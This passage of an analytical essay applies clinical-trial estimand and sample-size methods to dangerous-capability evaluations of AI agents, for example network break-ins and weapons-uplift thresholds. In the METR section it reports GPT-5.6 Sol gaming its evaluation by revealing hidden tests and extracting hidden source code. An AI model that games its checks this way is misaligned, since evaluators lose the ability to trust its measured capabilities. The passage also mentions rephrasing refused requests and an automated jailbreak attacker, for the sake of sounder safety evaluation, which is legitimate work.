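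ICH doesn't prescribe a strategy, and statisticians still disagree about which results should come first. In 2026, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended that journals print only treatment policy results in the main text and move the rest to supplementary material. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, objected that European guidance on diabetes drugs describes using the hypothetical strategy for rescue medication. The results of a sponsor's main analysis, agreed in advance with the European regulator, could therefore end up in the supplementary material. Three of the paper's five authors work for drug companies, which may prefer the strategy that gave dapagliflozin its larger effect. But they are right that treatment policy results also depend on assumptions when patients leave a trial, because the analyst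 must guess what other treatments those patients took afterward.

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) finds that the E9(R1) framework sometimes mixes up the estimand and the estimator, which it was meant to separate.

### An estimand for an AI agent

Some AI researchers have adopted the term "estimand". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the quantity a study is designed to estimate, and calls for researchers to define the estimand before they collect data. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews estimands for the tools and skills that AI agents use, and cites E9(R1).

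In a capability evaluation, the counterpart of the treatment is everything that the evaluators switch on. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. Those are two different treatments, so they need separate results. The treatment also includes the budget, such as a limit on time or computation. If the agent runs out of budget, evaluators can record a failure, just as a trial of a 50-milligram dose can count a patient who wasn't cured as a failure of that dose. The company's claim then holds only for that budget, and attackers may be willing to use a larger one.

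The variable is what the evaluators score. In a network test, a script might check whether the agent has retrieved a file from the target machine. This check is a proxy for a break-in, and the agent may find a way to pass it without breaking in.

The summary measure turns many scores into one number, and the choice of measure can change which agent appears more dangerous. Suppose two agents are each tested on ten networks. Agent A has a 10% chance of breaking in on each attempt, whichever network it targets. Agent B always breaks into one particular network and never into the other nine. Both have an average success rate of 10%. If an attacker picks a network at random and makes ten attempts on it, A has a 65% chance of getting in at least once, while B still has only a 10% chance. In the worst case, where the attacker picks the network the agent is most likely to break into, A succeeds on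 10% of attempts and B on all of them.

An average would hide the danger that agent B poses. But the worst case is harder to estimate, because the highest of several noisy results is often high by luck. If evaluators gave agent A ten attempts at each network, it would have about an even chance of getting into at least one of them three or more times. Its estimated worst case would then be 30% or higher, although the true figure is 10%.

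METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on intercurrent events. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks and estimated its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It sometimes used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

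eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the three results. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which put the time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When METR removed the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

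METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The confidence interval around the first reflects the uncertainty under a single rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. The choice among three rules changed the estimate more than twentyfold, whereas the choice between two strategies changed the dapagliflozin result by about a third. METR at least had a standard rule, and it published the other estimates too, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule.

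### One hundred attempts

Suppose evaluators let an agent make 100 attempts at breaking into networks, with these results:

- 10 genuine successes
- 5 attempts scored as successes because the agent exploited a flaw in the test
- 25 refusals
- 10 crashes of the test software
- 50 genuine failures

There are at least three ways to calculate the success rate. The last column of the table gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. This limit assumes that the attempts are independent, which repeated attempts at the same network may not be.

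| Rule | Successes | Rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything as scored | 15 of 100 | 15% | 22% |
| Count only genuine successes | 10 of 100 | 10% | 16% |
| Remove refusals, crashes and exploits | 10 of 60 | 17% | 27% |

The 15% is how often the scoring script recorded a success. It is of little use for claims about the world, because a real network doesn't have the test's flaw. Counting the 25 refusals and 10 crashes as failures also lowers the figure, so it isn't a cautious overestimate.

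The 10% comes from a composite strategy, in which a refusal, a crash or an exploit counts as a failure. That figure could support a claim about ordinary use, such as how often the agent breaks into a network for someone who asks once and gives up if it refuses or crashes.

People who want to misuse the agent can rephrase a refused request until the agent complies, get a copy without safeguards, or restart a crashed run. To support a claim about misuse, evaluators therefore need a hypothetical strategy for refusals and crashes, in which they estimate how often the agent would have succeeded if it had tried and the software had worked. Exploits need the same strategy, because an agent that took a shortcut may or may not have been able to break in without it.

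ICH accepts some hypothetical scenarios more readily than others. It accepts that it may be important to know how patients would have done without access to rescue medication, but it is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped a drug because of side effects would have done if they had continued, since in practice such patients do stop. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an agent that doesn't refuse is a realistic scenario, because attackers will try to create one.

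In equivalence and non-inferiority trials, a treatment policy strategy can hide a real difference between drugs, just as skipped tablets can. The ICH addendum therefore allows sponsors to choose an estimand better at revealing differences. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability has the same reason not to count refusals as failures, because each refusal counted as a failure makes the agent look less capable.

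The third figure, 17%, is an attempt to answer the hypothetical question by leaving out the 40 problem attempts. It is correct only if the agent would have succeeded on those 40 about as often as on the other 60. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The agent may refuse mainly when a task looks most harmful, and those tasks may be unusually hard or unusually easy for it.
- Software is more likely to crash during a long run, and a long run may be one in which the agent had already got far into the network.
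- An agent that spots a flaw in the scoring may also be good at spotting flaws in networks. On the other hand, it may have cheated because it couldn't do the task.

Evaluators can check how much the result depends on the assumption. The success rate is 10% if all 40 attempts would have failed and 50% if all 40 would have succeeded. With a threshold of 10%, evaluators could not clear this agent whatever they assumed about the 40 attempts. With a threshold of 20%, the estimate would reach the threshold if 10 of the 40 had succeeded. To clear the agent, evaluators would have to argue that its success rate on those attempts was below one in four, even before allowing for chance. ICH calls this a *tipping point analysis* and recommends planning such checks in advance.

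AI evaluators can repeat attempts, which gives them a big advantage over drug statisticians, who can't return a patient to the first week of a trial and withhold the rescue medication. Evaluators can fix the software and rerun the 10 crashed attempts, close the loophole and rerun the 5 exploits, and give the 25 refused tasks to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If 12 of these 40 new attempts succeed, the success rate over all 100 attempts is 22%, based on observed results rather than an assumption about the missing attempts. The new version may differ from the original in other ways, so evaluators should also compare the two on harmless tasks.

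When evaluators can't repeat the attempts, they should at least publish all five counts, so that a reader who disagrees with their rule can apply another. ICH similarly asks sponsors to report the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each group. Readers should also be careful when they compare two models after removing each model's refusals. If the models refused different tasks, their scores cover different sets of tasks.

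### A fixed benchmark or the tasks it represents

The last part of the estimand is the population of tasks. A company may want to claim that its agent does badly on the ten networks in a test, or more broadly that it does badly on networks of that kind.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

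If a model always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong on a 100-question test, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because running the test again would give the same score. But another 100 questions of the same kind might include more that it can't answer. The 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all questions of this kind, runs from about 72% to 88%, and repeating the same questions would not narrow it.

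With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

- for benchmark accuracy: √[ *W*/(*nk*) ]
- for generalized accuracy: √[ *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) ]

*W* is the variance within questions, which measures how inconsistent the model is when it gets the same question again. *B* is the variance between questions, which measures how much its chance of success differs from one question to another. More runs shrink only the terms that contain *k*, so beyond some point an evaluator has to write more questions to estimate the generalized accuracy more precisely.

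Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy (accuracy on that kind of question) than for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions), and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

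Evaluators most often calculate an interval by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, because it treats the questions as a random sample even when the evaluator cares only about those questions. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrows the interval.

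NIST narrowed the intervals further with *generalized linear mixed models*, which are standard in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the chance *p* of a correct answer follows

log[ *p*/(1 − *p*) ] = ability − difficulty

where each AI model has an ability, and each question's difficulty is a random draw from a bell curve. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would answer a question of average difficulty (zero) correctly about 80% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 about 35% of the time. By estimating all the abilities and difficulties together, the analyst can get more information out of the same answers. The method needs more assumptions, and the narrower intervals are trustworthy only if those assumptions roughly hold, but the analyst can check some of them against the data.

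The estimates can also reveal problems with the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or perhaps the writers misjudged the difficulty for people too. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models had similar average scores of about 83%. On the first, word problems about simple tables, some questions were much harder than others, and the models answered each one fairly consistently. On the second, spotting logical fallacies, the questions differed less in difficulty, and the models were less consistent when given the same one again.

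None of the three benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, but the distinction matters even more in tests that do, because they are often smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the Zero Energy range, which is strong evidence about its performance on that range. But the range is only one network, so the sample size for estimating performance on networks of that kind is one, however many times the model attempts it.

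Claims about misuse usually concern the wider set, since attackers choose their own targets. Even generalized accuracy covers only tasks similar to those in the test, and test networks aren't a random sample of the networks attackers might choose. Attackers don't choose at random either, and if they can find out which networks an agent is good at breaking into, its average success rate will understate the danger, as it does for agent B.

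## Choosing the primary endpoint and the decision threshold

Evaluators who test an AI agent on a hundred networks get many measures of its performance, such as how often it retrieved the target file, how far it got when it failed and how many security flaws it found. If they choose which measure matters most only after seeing the results, they can probably find one that supports the conclusion the company wanted.

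Drug sponsors avoid this by choosing a *primary endpoint*, the measured outcome on which a trial's main conclusion rests. Under E9, a trial should generally have only one. ICH wants it to provide the most clinically relevant and convincing evidence about the trial's main objective, and recommends a measure that earlier studies have shown to be reliable and valid. The protocol has to define the endpoint exactly. "Mortality" isn't exact enough, because a drug that delays most deaths by six months could lengthen average survival without changing the share of patients alive after five years. The sponsor should almost never redefine the endpoint after learning which patients received the drug, because the bias this introduces is hard to assess.

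If no single measurement is enough, the sponsor can combine several into a composite score, using a formula fixed in advance. ICH advises against a primary endpoint that combines benefits and harms into one rating of "usefulness", because two drugs with very different effects can get the same rating. Averages cause a similar problem in AI evaluations. Suppose graders score a plan for a weapon out of 10 for novelty, detail and feasibility, and give it 9, 9 and 3. The average is 7, although the plan probably wouldn't work. Using the lowest score would fix that case, but a plan that copies an existing weapon would then score low because it isn't novel, even though the weapon could still kill people. The right formula depends on which threat the evaluators have in mind.

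Sponsors also turn measurements into yes-or-no outcomes, for example by counting the patients whose diastolic blood pressure falls below 90. ICH asks them to set such cut-offs in advance and to allow for the resulting loss of information, which can be large. When a measurement follows a bell curve, a trial that only counts how many patients are above average needs about 57% more patients to detect a small effect than one that compares the measurements themselves.

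### Surrogate endpoints

Diabetes trials often measure blood sugar, but patients care more about avoiding heart attacks and other complications. Blood sugar is a *surrogate endpoint*, which stands in for an outcome that investigators can't practically measure. ICH accepts surrogates with caution. Many treatments have greatly improved a surrogate but harmed patients, and others have helped patients without affecting the surrogate. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, but the 2007 analysis suggested that it also raised the risk of a heart attack. Even a surrogate that predicts the outcome may not show how large the benefit is, so doctors can't easily weigh the benefit against side effects.

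Nearly every endpoint in a dangerous-capability evaluation is also a surrogate, because evaluators have to measure proxies for real attacks. They therefore need evidence that the surrogate is a good one. For drugs, ICH looks for a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the clinical outcome, studies in which the surrogate predicts that outcome, and trials in which treatments that change the surrogate also change the outcome.

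AI evaluators could collect similar evidence. Experts can explain why an attacker would need the skill that a test measures. Evaluators can check whether models with higher scores also do better at a realistic but harmless version of the task. The most convincing evidence would come from deliberately changing a model's score, for instance by training it to forget some virology, and checking whether people who use it then do worse in the laboratory.

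A surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another that treats the same disease in a different way, as ICH warns. Similarly, a relationship that evaluators found among chatbots may not hold for agents that can run software and look things up.

### From a test score to real harm

To use a low score on a question set to rule out harm, evaluators have to make at least two assumptions: that the model can't do the realistic task or help a person do it, and that someone who can't do that task can't cause the harm.

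Evaluators can test the first of these assumptions, but doing so is expensive. They would need several models with different scores, and enough people using each one to attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. The other assumption is about the world outside the laboratory. To assess it, evaluators depend on a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, how, and what currently stops them. Experts build threat models from past attacks and their own knowledge. There have been few past attacks with biological weapons, so threat models for them rely heavily on expert opinion.

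In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the conditions for inferring that a model is safe from its failure on a test. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm and brought out its full abilities, and the test must be one that any dangerous model would pass. A low score gives little reassurance if the model could help with an attack in a way that doesn't require the tested skill. For example, a model that fails a test of laboratory troubleshooting could still be dangerous if an attacker could hire someone else to do the laboratory work.

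A good test for ruling out a capability may be a bad test for showing that a model has it. A model that can't write simple programs almost certainly can't write sophisticated malware, so an easy programming test can rule out that capability. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model can write such malware, because many harmless models can write simple programs.

The statistical error rate doesn't cover a mistake about the surrogate. Suppose evaluators limit the chance of a false clearance to 5%, but one in five models capable of a real attack would do it without the tested skill and really do fall below the threshold on the test. If the evaluation clears those models 90% of the time, a dangerous model's chance of passing is up to

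0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

or 22%. A much larger test would hardly help. It would catch almost all of the other dangerous models but clear almost all of the ones that don't need the skill, so about 20% would still get through.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human has thought of.

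They are even more doubtful about predictions for future models. Developers hope to see a lesser skill appear as a warning before the dangerous one, and to stop in time. That works only if the lesser skill has to come first and the gap is long enough to run the tests. Nobody has a reliable method for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and help readers a lot. The requirement to halt is much more demanding, since they conclude that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. Whether that counts against the proposal or against the developers depends on who should bear the risk when the evidence is poor.

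### Knowledge, refusals and harmful answers

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured three things that evaluators often report separately: how much hazardous knowledge a model has, how well it resists an automated attacker over several rounds of conversation, and how usable its answers are when it complies.

They argue that none of these can measure risk by itself. A model with extensive knowledge may refuse to share it, while a model that refuses most requests may give dangerous answers to the rest. A score for how harmful the answers are doesn't account for how often the model answers.

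The results support this, at least for knowledge and resistance. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude scored 90 out of 100 for resisting the attacker and DeepSeek scored 60. In a small cybersecurity pilot, three older models all answered more than 98% of the knowledge questions correctly, but their resistance scores ranged from 32 to 61.

Combining the scores creates other problems. Jin and colleagues calculate *expected harm* by multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by the average severity of those answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm is also 69.6. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 82% of requests, with an average severity of 78.0, so its expected harm is 63.9. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore appears safer, even though the answers it gave were more severe.

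However, only 1% of the requests to Claude ended in a written refusal. Another 17% returned an empty response, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the text. Counting only written refusals raises Claude's expected harm to 77.2 and makes it appear more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower figure is relevant to users of the filtered product, and the higher one to anyone with unfiltered access.

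The severity scores may be unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44% of the chemistry questions right, against 79% for Claude Opus 4.8, but its answers scored within nine points of Claude's for severity. Perhaps the requests were easy, or perhaps the grader, a small language model, couldn't tell a plausible procedure from one that works. When three human experts graded 50 of the answers, their average was 42 and the automated grader's was 60. If the danger threshold were 50, the average answer would be above it by the automated grader's scores but below it by the experts'.

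Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. That is reasonable, but a threshold requires an absolute measure. Their framework also tests only what the model writes, not whether anyone could use the answer in a laboratory or what an agent could do over a long period.

They refuse to reduce their results to one score, which is compatible with E9's preference for one primary endpoint if evaluators choose one endpoint for each claim. For a claim about the public product, the endpoint could be how often people complete a realistic task with the safeguards on. For a claim about what would happen if someone stole the model, it should be how often they succeed with the safeguards off. Knowledge and refusal scores can then help explain the result without deciding it.

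### What Anthropic and OpenAI concluded

Developers publish their conclusions in *system cards*, which are reports on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main CB-2 results for the later Mythos 5.2.

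According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical, the company's top tier for cybersecurity, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

The table compares four decisions, including an older one by OpenAI on biology.

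| Decision | Threshold | Evidence | Conclusion and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, new weapons, November 2026 | Replaces rare experts | Two scenarios, 16 participants in each | Not reached, on judgement |
| Anthropic's Sonnet 5, AI research, June 2026 | Automated AI research and development | Lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test | Not reached, on scores relative to another model |
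| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, September 2026 | Critical | Test results and expert assessment | Reached, on scores and judgement |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, biology, 2025 | Meaningfully helps a novice cause severe harm | No definitive evidence | Treated as reached, as a precaution |

The test of Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work.

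Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 96%, and the uncertainty is probably larger because people on the same team influence each other. More importantly, the participants and graders were guessing how the work would have gone without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion. A reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have changed it.

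The definition of CB-2 has also changed. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card, describes it as significantly helping expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both new weapons and automated AI research. The newer wording may well be better, but "not reached" in September does not mean quite the same thing as it did in April. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

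Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections.

For AI research, people disagree even about which conclusion the evidence supports. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 describes a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. People can argue indefinitely about whether 1.9 is dramatic. Neither figure would meet OpenAI's threshold, which is a generation of progress in a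 fifth of the time, if the two companies' measures are comparable.

### When a test can no longer rule a capability out

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It scored 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym, so of the two, only ExploitGym can still measure improvement.

Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out claims, because passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model has the dangerous capability. The developer then needs a harder and more realistic test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a progression. Developers can begin by comparing a new model with an older one on benchmarks, then test whether it removes a specific obstacle for attackers, and finally simulate much of an attack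 from beginning to end.

Each step costs more and usually yields fewer observations. In an outside review of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depended on labour-intensive human evaluations and, as far as the reviewers knew, had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. A developer may therefore have only a few dozen observations on the question that matters, alongside thousands of answers to questions that no longer do.

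One response is *precautionary classification*, in which a developer treats a model as dangerous because it can't show otherwise. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The model's *System card* reports that Anthropic could not rule out the level of help with weapons that called for those safeguards. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents, preserves the full sentence). OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification.

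The case for precaution is simple arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if *qL* is greater than *C*, or

*q* > *C*/*L*

If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards themselves, the developer should use the safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. Waiting for definitive evidence would be a serious mistake. But the safeguards do some harm, and some of it is to defenders. At launch, Astra could review code for security but could not write exploits, which defenders also use to check whether a flaw is serious.

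The main objection is that a precautionary classification leaves the threshold undefined. "We can't rule it out" is informative only if the developer has said what would have ruled it out. Otherwise the developer can put model after model in the same category without learning which of them have the capability it describes. Precaution also remains voluntary. When Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, it assumed that the model might have reached the threshold. A year later, when it was unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, it assumed that the model had not. An article on gentic.news argues that weak measurement biases conclusions towards "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. The argument seems right wherever the developer presumes safety, though Mythos 5 did at least have safeguards.

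Developers could keep the benefits of precaution by writing the rule down in advance. Under FDA's 2008 limits for diabetes drugs, a drug with an upper limit between 1.3 and 1.8 could go on sale while the company ran a larger trial. An AI developer could commit to treating a model as dangerous unless the upper limit on its success rate is below a stated number, and to keeping its safeguards until a better test brings the limit below that number.

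### Three ways to justify a threshold

That number has to come from somewhere. A developer can work it out from a threat model. Suppose experts think an attacker could make *n* independent attempts on a network before the defenders stopped it, and society will accept a probability *r* that at least one attempt succeeds. The highest acceptable success rate per attempt is then

1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*)

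With 30 attempts and a 10% limit on the overall risk, the threshold per attempt is about 0.35%, so the 10% threshold in the earlier example would have been far too lenient.

This method lets anyone see how the threshold was derived and dispute it, but its inputs are guesses. If the attacker could make only 5 attempts, the threshold would be 2.1%, and with 300 attempts it would be 0.035%, sixty times lower. The experts may also be wrong about what stops attackers. A model that can't remove the obstacle they identified might still help someone get around it.

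Alternatively, the developer can set the threshold at the level of human performance. This makes scores easier to interpret, but the comparison group has to match the claim, such as novices for a claim that the model helps novices, or specialists for a claim that it can replace specialists. Participants also need enough time and motivation to do their best. Few specialists are usually available, which makes the estimate of their average imprecise. If ten specialists average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for their true average runs from about 29% to 51%, so a model that scores 35% could be above or below that average.

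An expert-level threshold on a test can overstate a model's danger, because the model may match experts on the test but not at work. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on SecureBio's question sets, which left out most of the difficulty of laboratory work. Such a threshold can also understate the danger, because a model somewhat worse than an expert may still be dangerous if anyone can run a thousand copies of it overnight.

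The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an earlier one that the developer judged acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum gives two versions of this comparison. The new model must be either less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that was safe with safeguards and protected by the same ones. In 2025, Anthropic's policy did not require new tests of Claude Opus 4.1 because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. To meet that description, it would have needed at least four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) on risk-relevant tests, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily.

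A developer that always compares a new model with the one just before it can miss a large cumulative increase. Neither of two successive 3.9-fold increases would trigger the fourfold rule, although together they amount to a fifteenfold increase. Statisticians call the same problem in non-inferiority trials *biocreep*, because each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and still pass. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full set of tests.

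The comparison is also only as reliable as the original judgement that the reference model's risk was acceptable. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July, it reasoned that the biological and chemical risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, whose CB-2 assessment had been very unclear a month earlier. Months of public use without a known attack would be some evidence that a reference model was acceptable, but only weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the model's safeguards were on throughout, those months would also provide little evidence about what someone could do after stealing the model and removing them.

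## Setting the sample size and the error rates

Once a company and its evaluators have set a threshold, they have to decide how many attempts the agent will make. Some tests are too small to support the company's claim, whatever the result. For example, a ten-attempt test can't show that an agent's success rate is below a 10% threshold, even if the agent fails every time.

### What the calculation has to include

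ICH guidance calls for a trial to have enough patients to answer its main question reliably, and a sponsor who chooses the number on another basis has to justify it. E9 lists the inputs to the sample-size calculation, and the table gives a version of each for a test of network intrusion.

| Item in E9 | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Primary endpoint | Whether the agent breaks in |
| Test statistic | Number of successful attempts |
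| Null hypothesis | The true success rate is 10% or more |
| Alternative ("working") hypothesis | The true success rate is 2% |
| Type I error | 5% chance of a false clearance |
| Type II error | 20% chance of a false alarm |
| Withdrawals and protocol violations | Rerun crashes, and give refused tasks to a version that doesn't refuse |

The sample size depends heavily on the working hypothesis, which is an assumption. Sponsors have to state its basis, which should normally be published data or earlier trials. ICH also suggests giving a range of sample sizes in case the assumption is wrong.

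The required sample size can vary widely with the assumed true rate. *KinyaMed* (2026), which plans an evaluation of medical AI, includes a test of whether a system labels fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine. For 80% power, the test needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2%, but 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

The error rates in the table follow E9's conventions (5% or less for type I, 10% to 20% for type II), but ICH accepts other values and sometimes prefers them. The choice of type I error rate may depend on how plausible the hypothesis was before the trial and on the intended impact of the result. ICH also advises sponsors to keep the type II error rate as low as they can, especially if the trial would be hard to repeat.

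### Plans that allow no successes

The simplest plan is to clear the agent only if every attempt fails. To limit false clearances to 5%, evaluators set *p* to the threshold in the earlier formula for *n* failures in a row, and choose *n* so that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which means that

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
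| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low rates, *n* is close to 3/*p*, so a threshold ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts.

Evaluators can also use the results of a finished test to calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If all *n* attempts failed, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 14% for 20 attempts. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) notes that this is a special case of an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

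Meeting the 0.35% threshold derived earlier for an attacker with 30 attempts would take about 850 failures in a row. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. At $200 per attempt, the test would cost about $170,000. A large developer can easily afford that before a major release, but an outside evaluator may not be able to.

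### Allowing for a few successes

Safe agents often fail under the 29-attempt plan. An agent with a true success rate of 2% is well below the 10% threshold, but it has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts and therefore failing the test. Evaluators can reduce these false alarms by running more attempts and allowing a few successes. In every plan below, an agent with a true rate of exactly 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

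| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% | 41% |
| 76 | 3 | 93% | 47% |

If the company expects a rate of about 2%, the 61-attempt plan keeps the type II error below 20%, and the 76-attempt plan keeps it below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the agent is more likely to fail than pass under all four plans. To give such an agent an 80% chance of passing, the company would need to run about 180 attempts and allow up to 11 successes.

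Evaluators could easily overlook this problem if they assumed that a safe agent never succeeds, because twenty-nine attempts would then seem to give 100% power. ICH warns about a similar mistake in non-inferiority trials. A sponsor who assumes that the two drugs are equally good when calculating the sample size will recruit too few patients if the new drug is slightly worse.

Adding attempts can reduce the test's power. With 45 attempts, evaluators still can't allow a single success, so an agent with a true rate of 2% has only a 40% chance of passing, compared with 56% for the 29-attempt plan. *KinyaMed* guards against this by accepting a sample size only if the next nine sizes also have enough power.

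### How strict the error limits should be

If evaluators presume that a model is dangerous, type I errors put dangerous models on the market and mostly harm the public, while type II errors mostly harm the company. So the type I limit should depend on how harmful a false clearance would be, rather than default to the conventional 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to derive a limit from the costs. The reasoning is the same as for precautionary safeguards: if releasing a dangerous model would cost 50 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, a release is worthwhile only if the odds that the model is dangerous are no higher than 1 to 50. When a model passes a test, those odds change as follows:

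odds after = odds before × (chance that a dangerous model passes ÷ chance that a safe model passes)

Suppose evaluators think an agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 10%, which they consider dangerous, or 2%, which they consider safe. If the agent passes under the 46-attempt plan, the odds that it is dangerous fall from 1 to about 0.06, which is a chance of about 6%. That is too high, because the limit of 1 to 50 corresponds to a chance of about 2%.

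A plan that allows up to two successes in 77 attempts would be strict enough. The dangerous agent would pass 1.4% of the time and the safe one 80% of the time, so an agent that passed would have about a 1.7% chance of being dangerous. This plan takes only 31 more attempts than the 46-attempt plan, whereas lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% multiplies the minimum number of attempts by ten.

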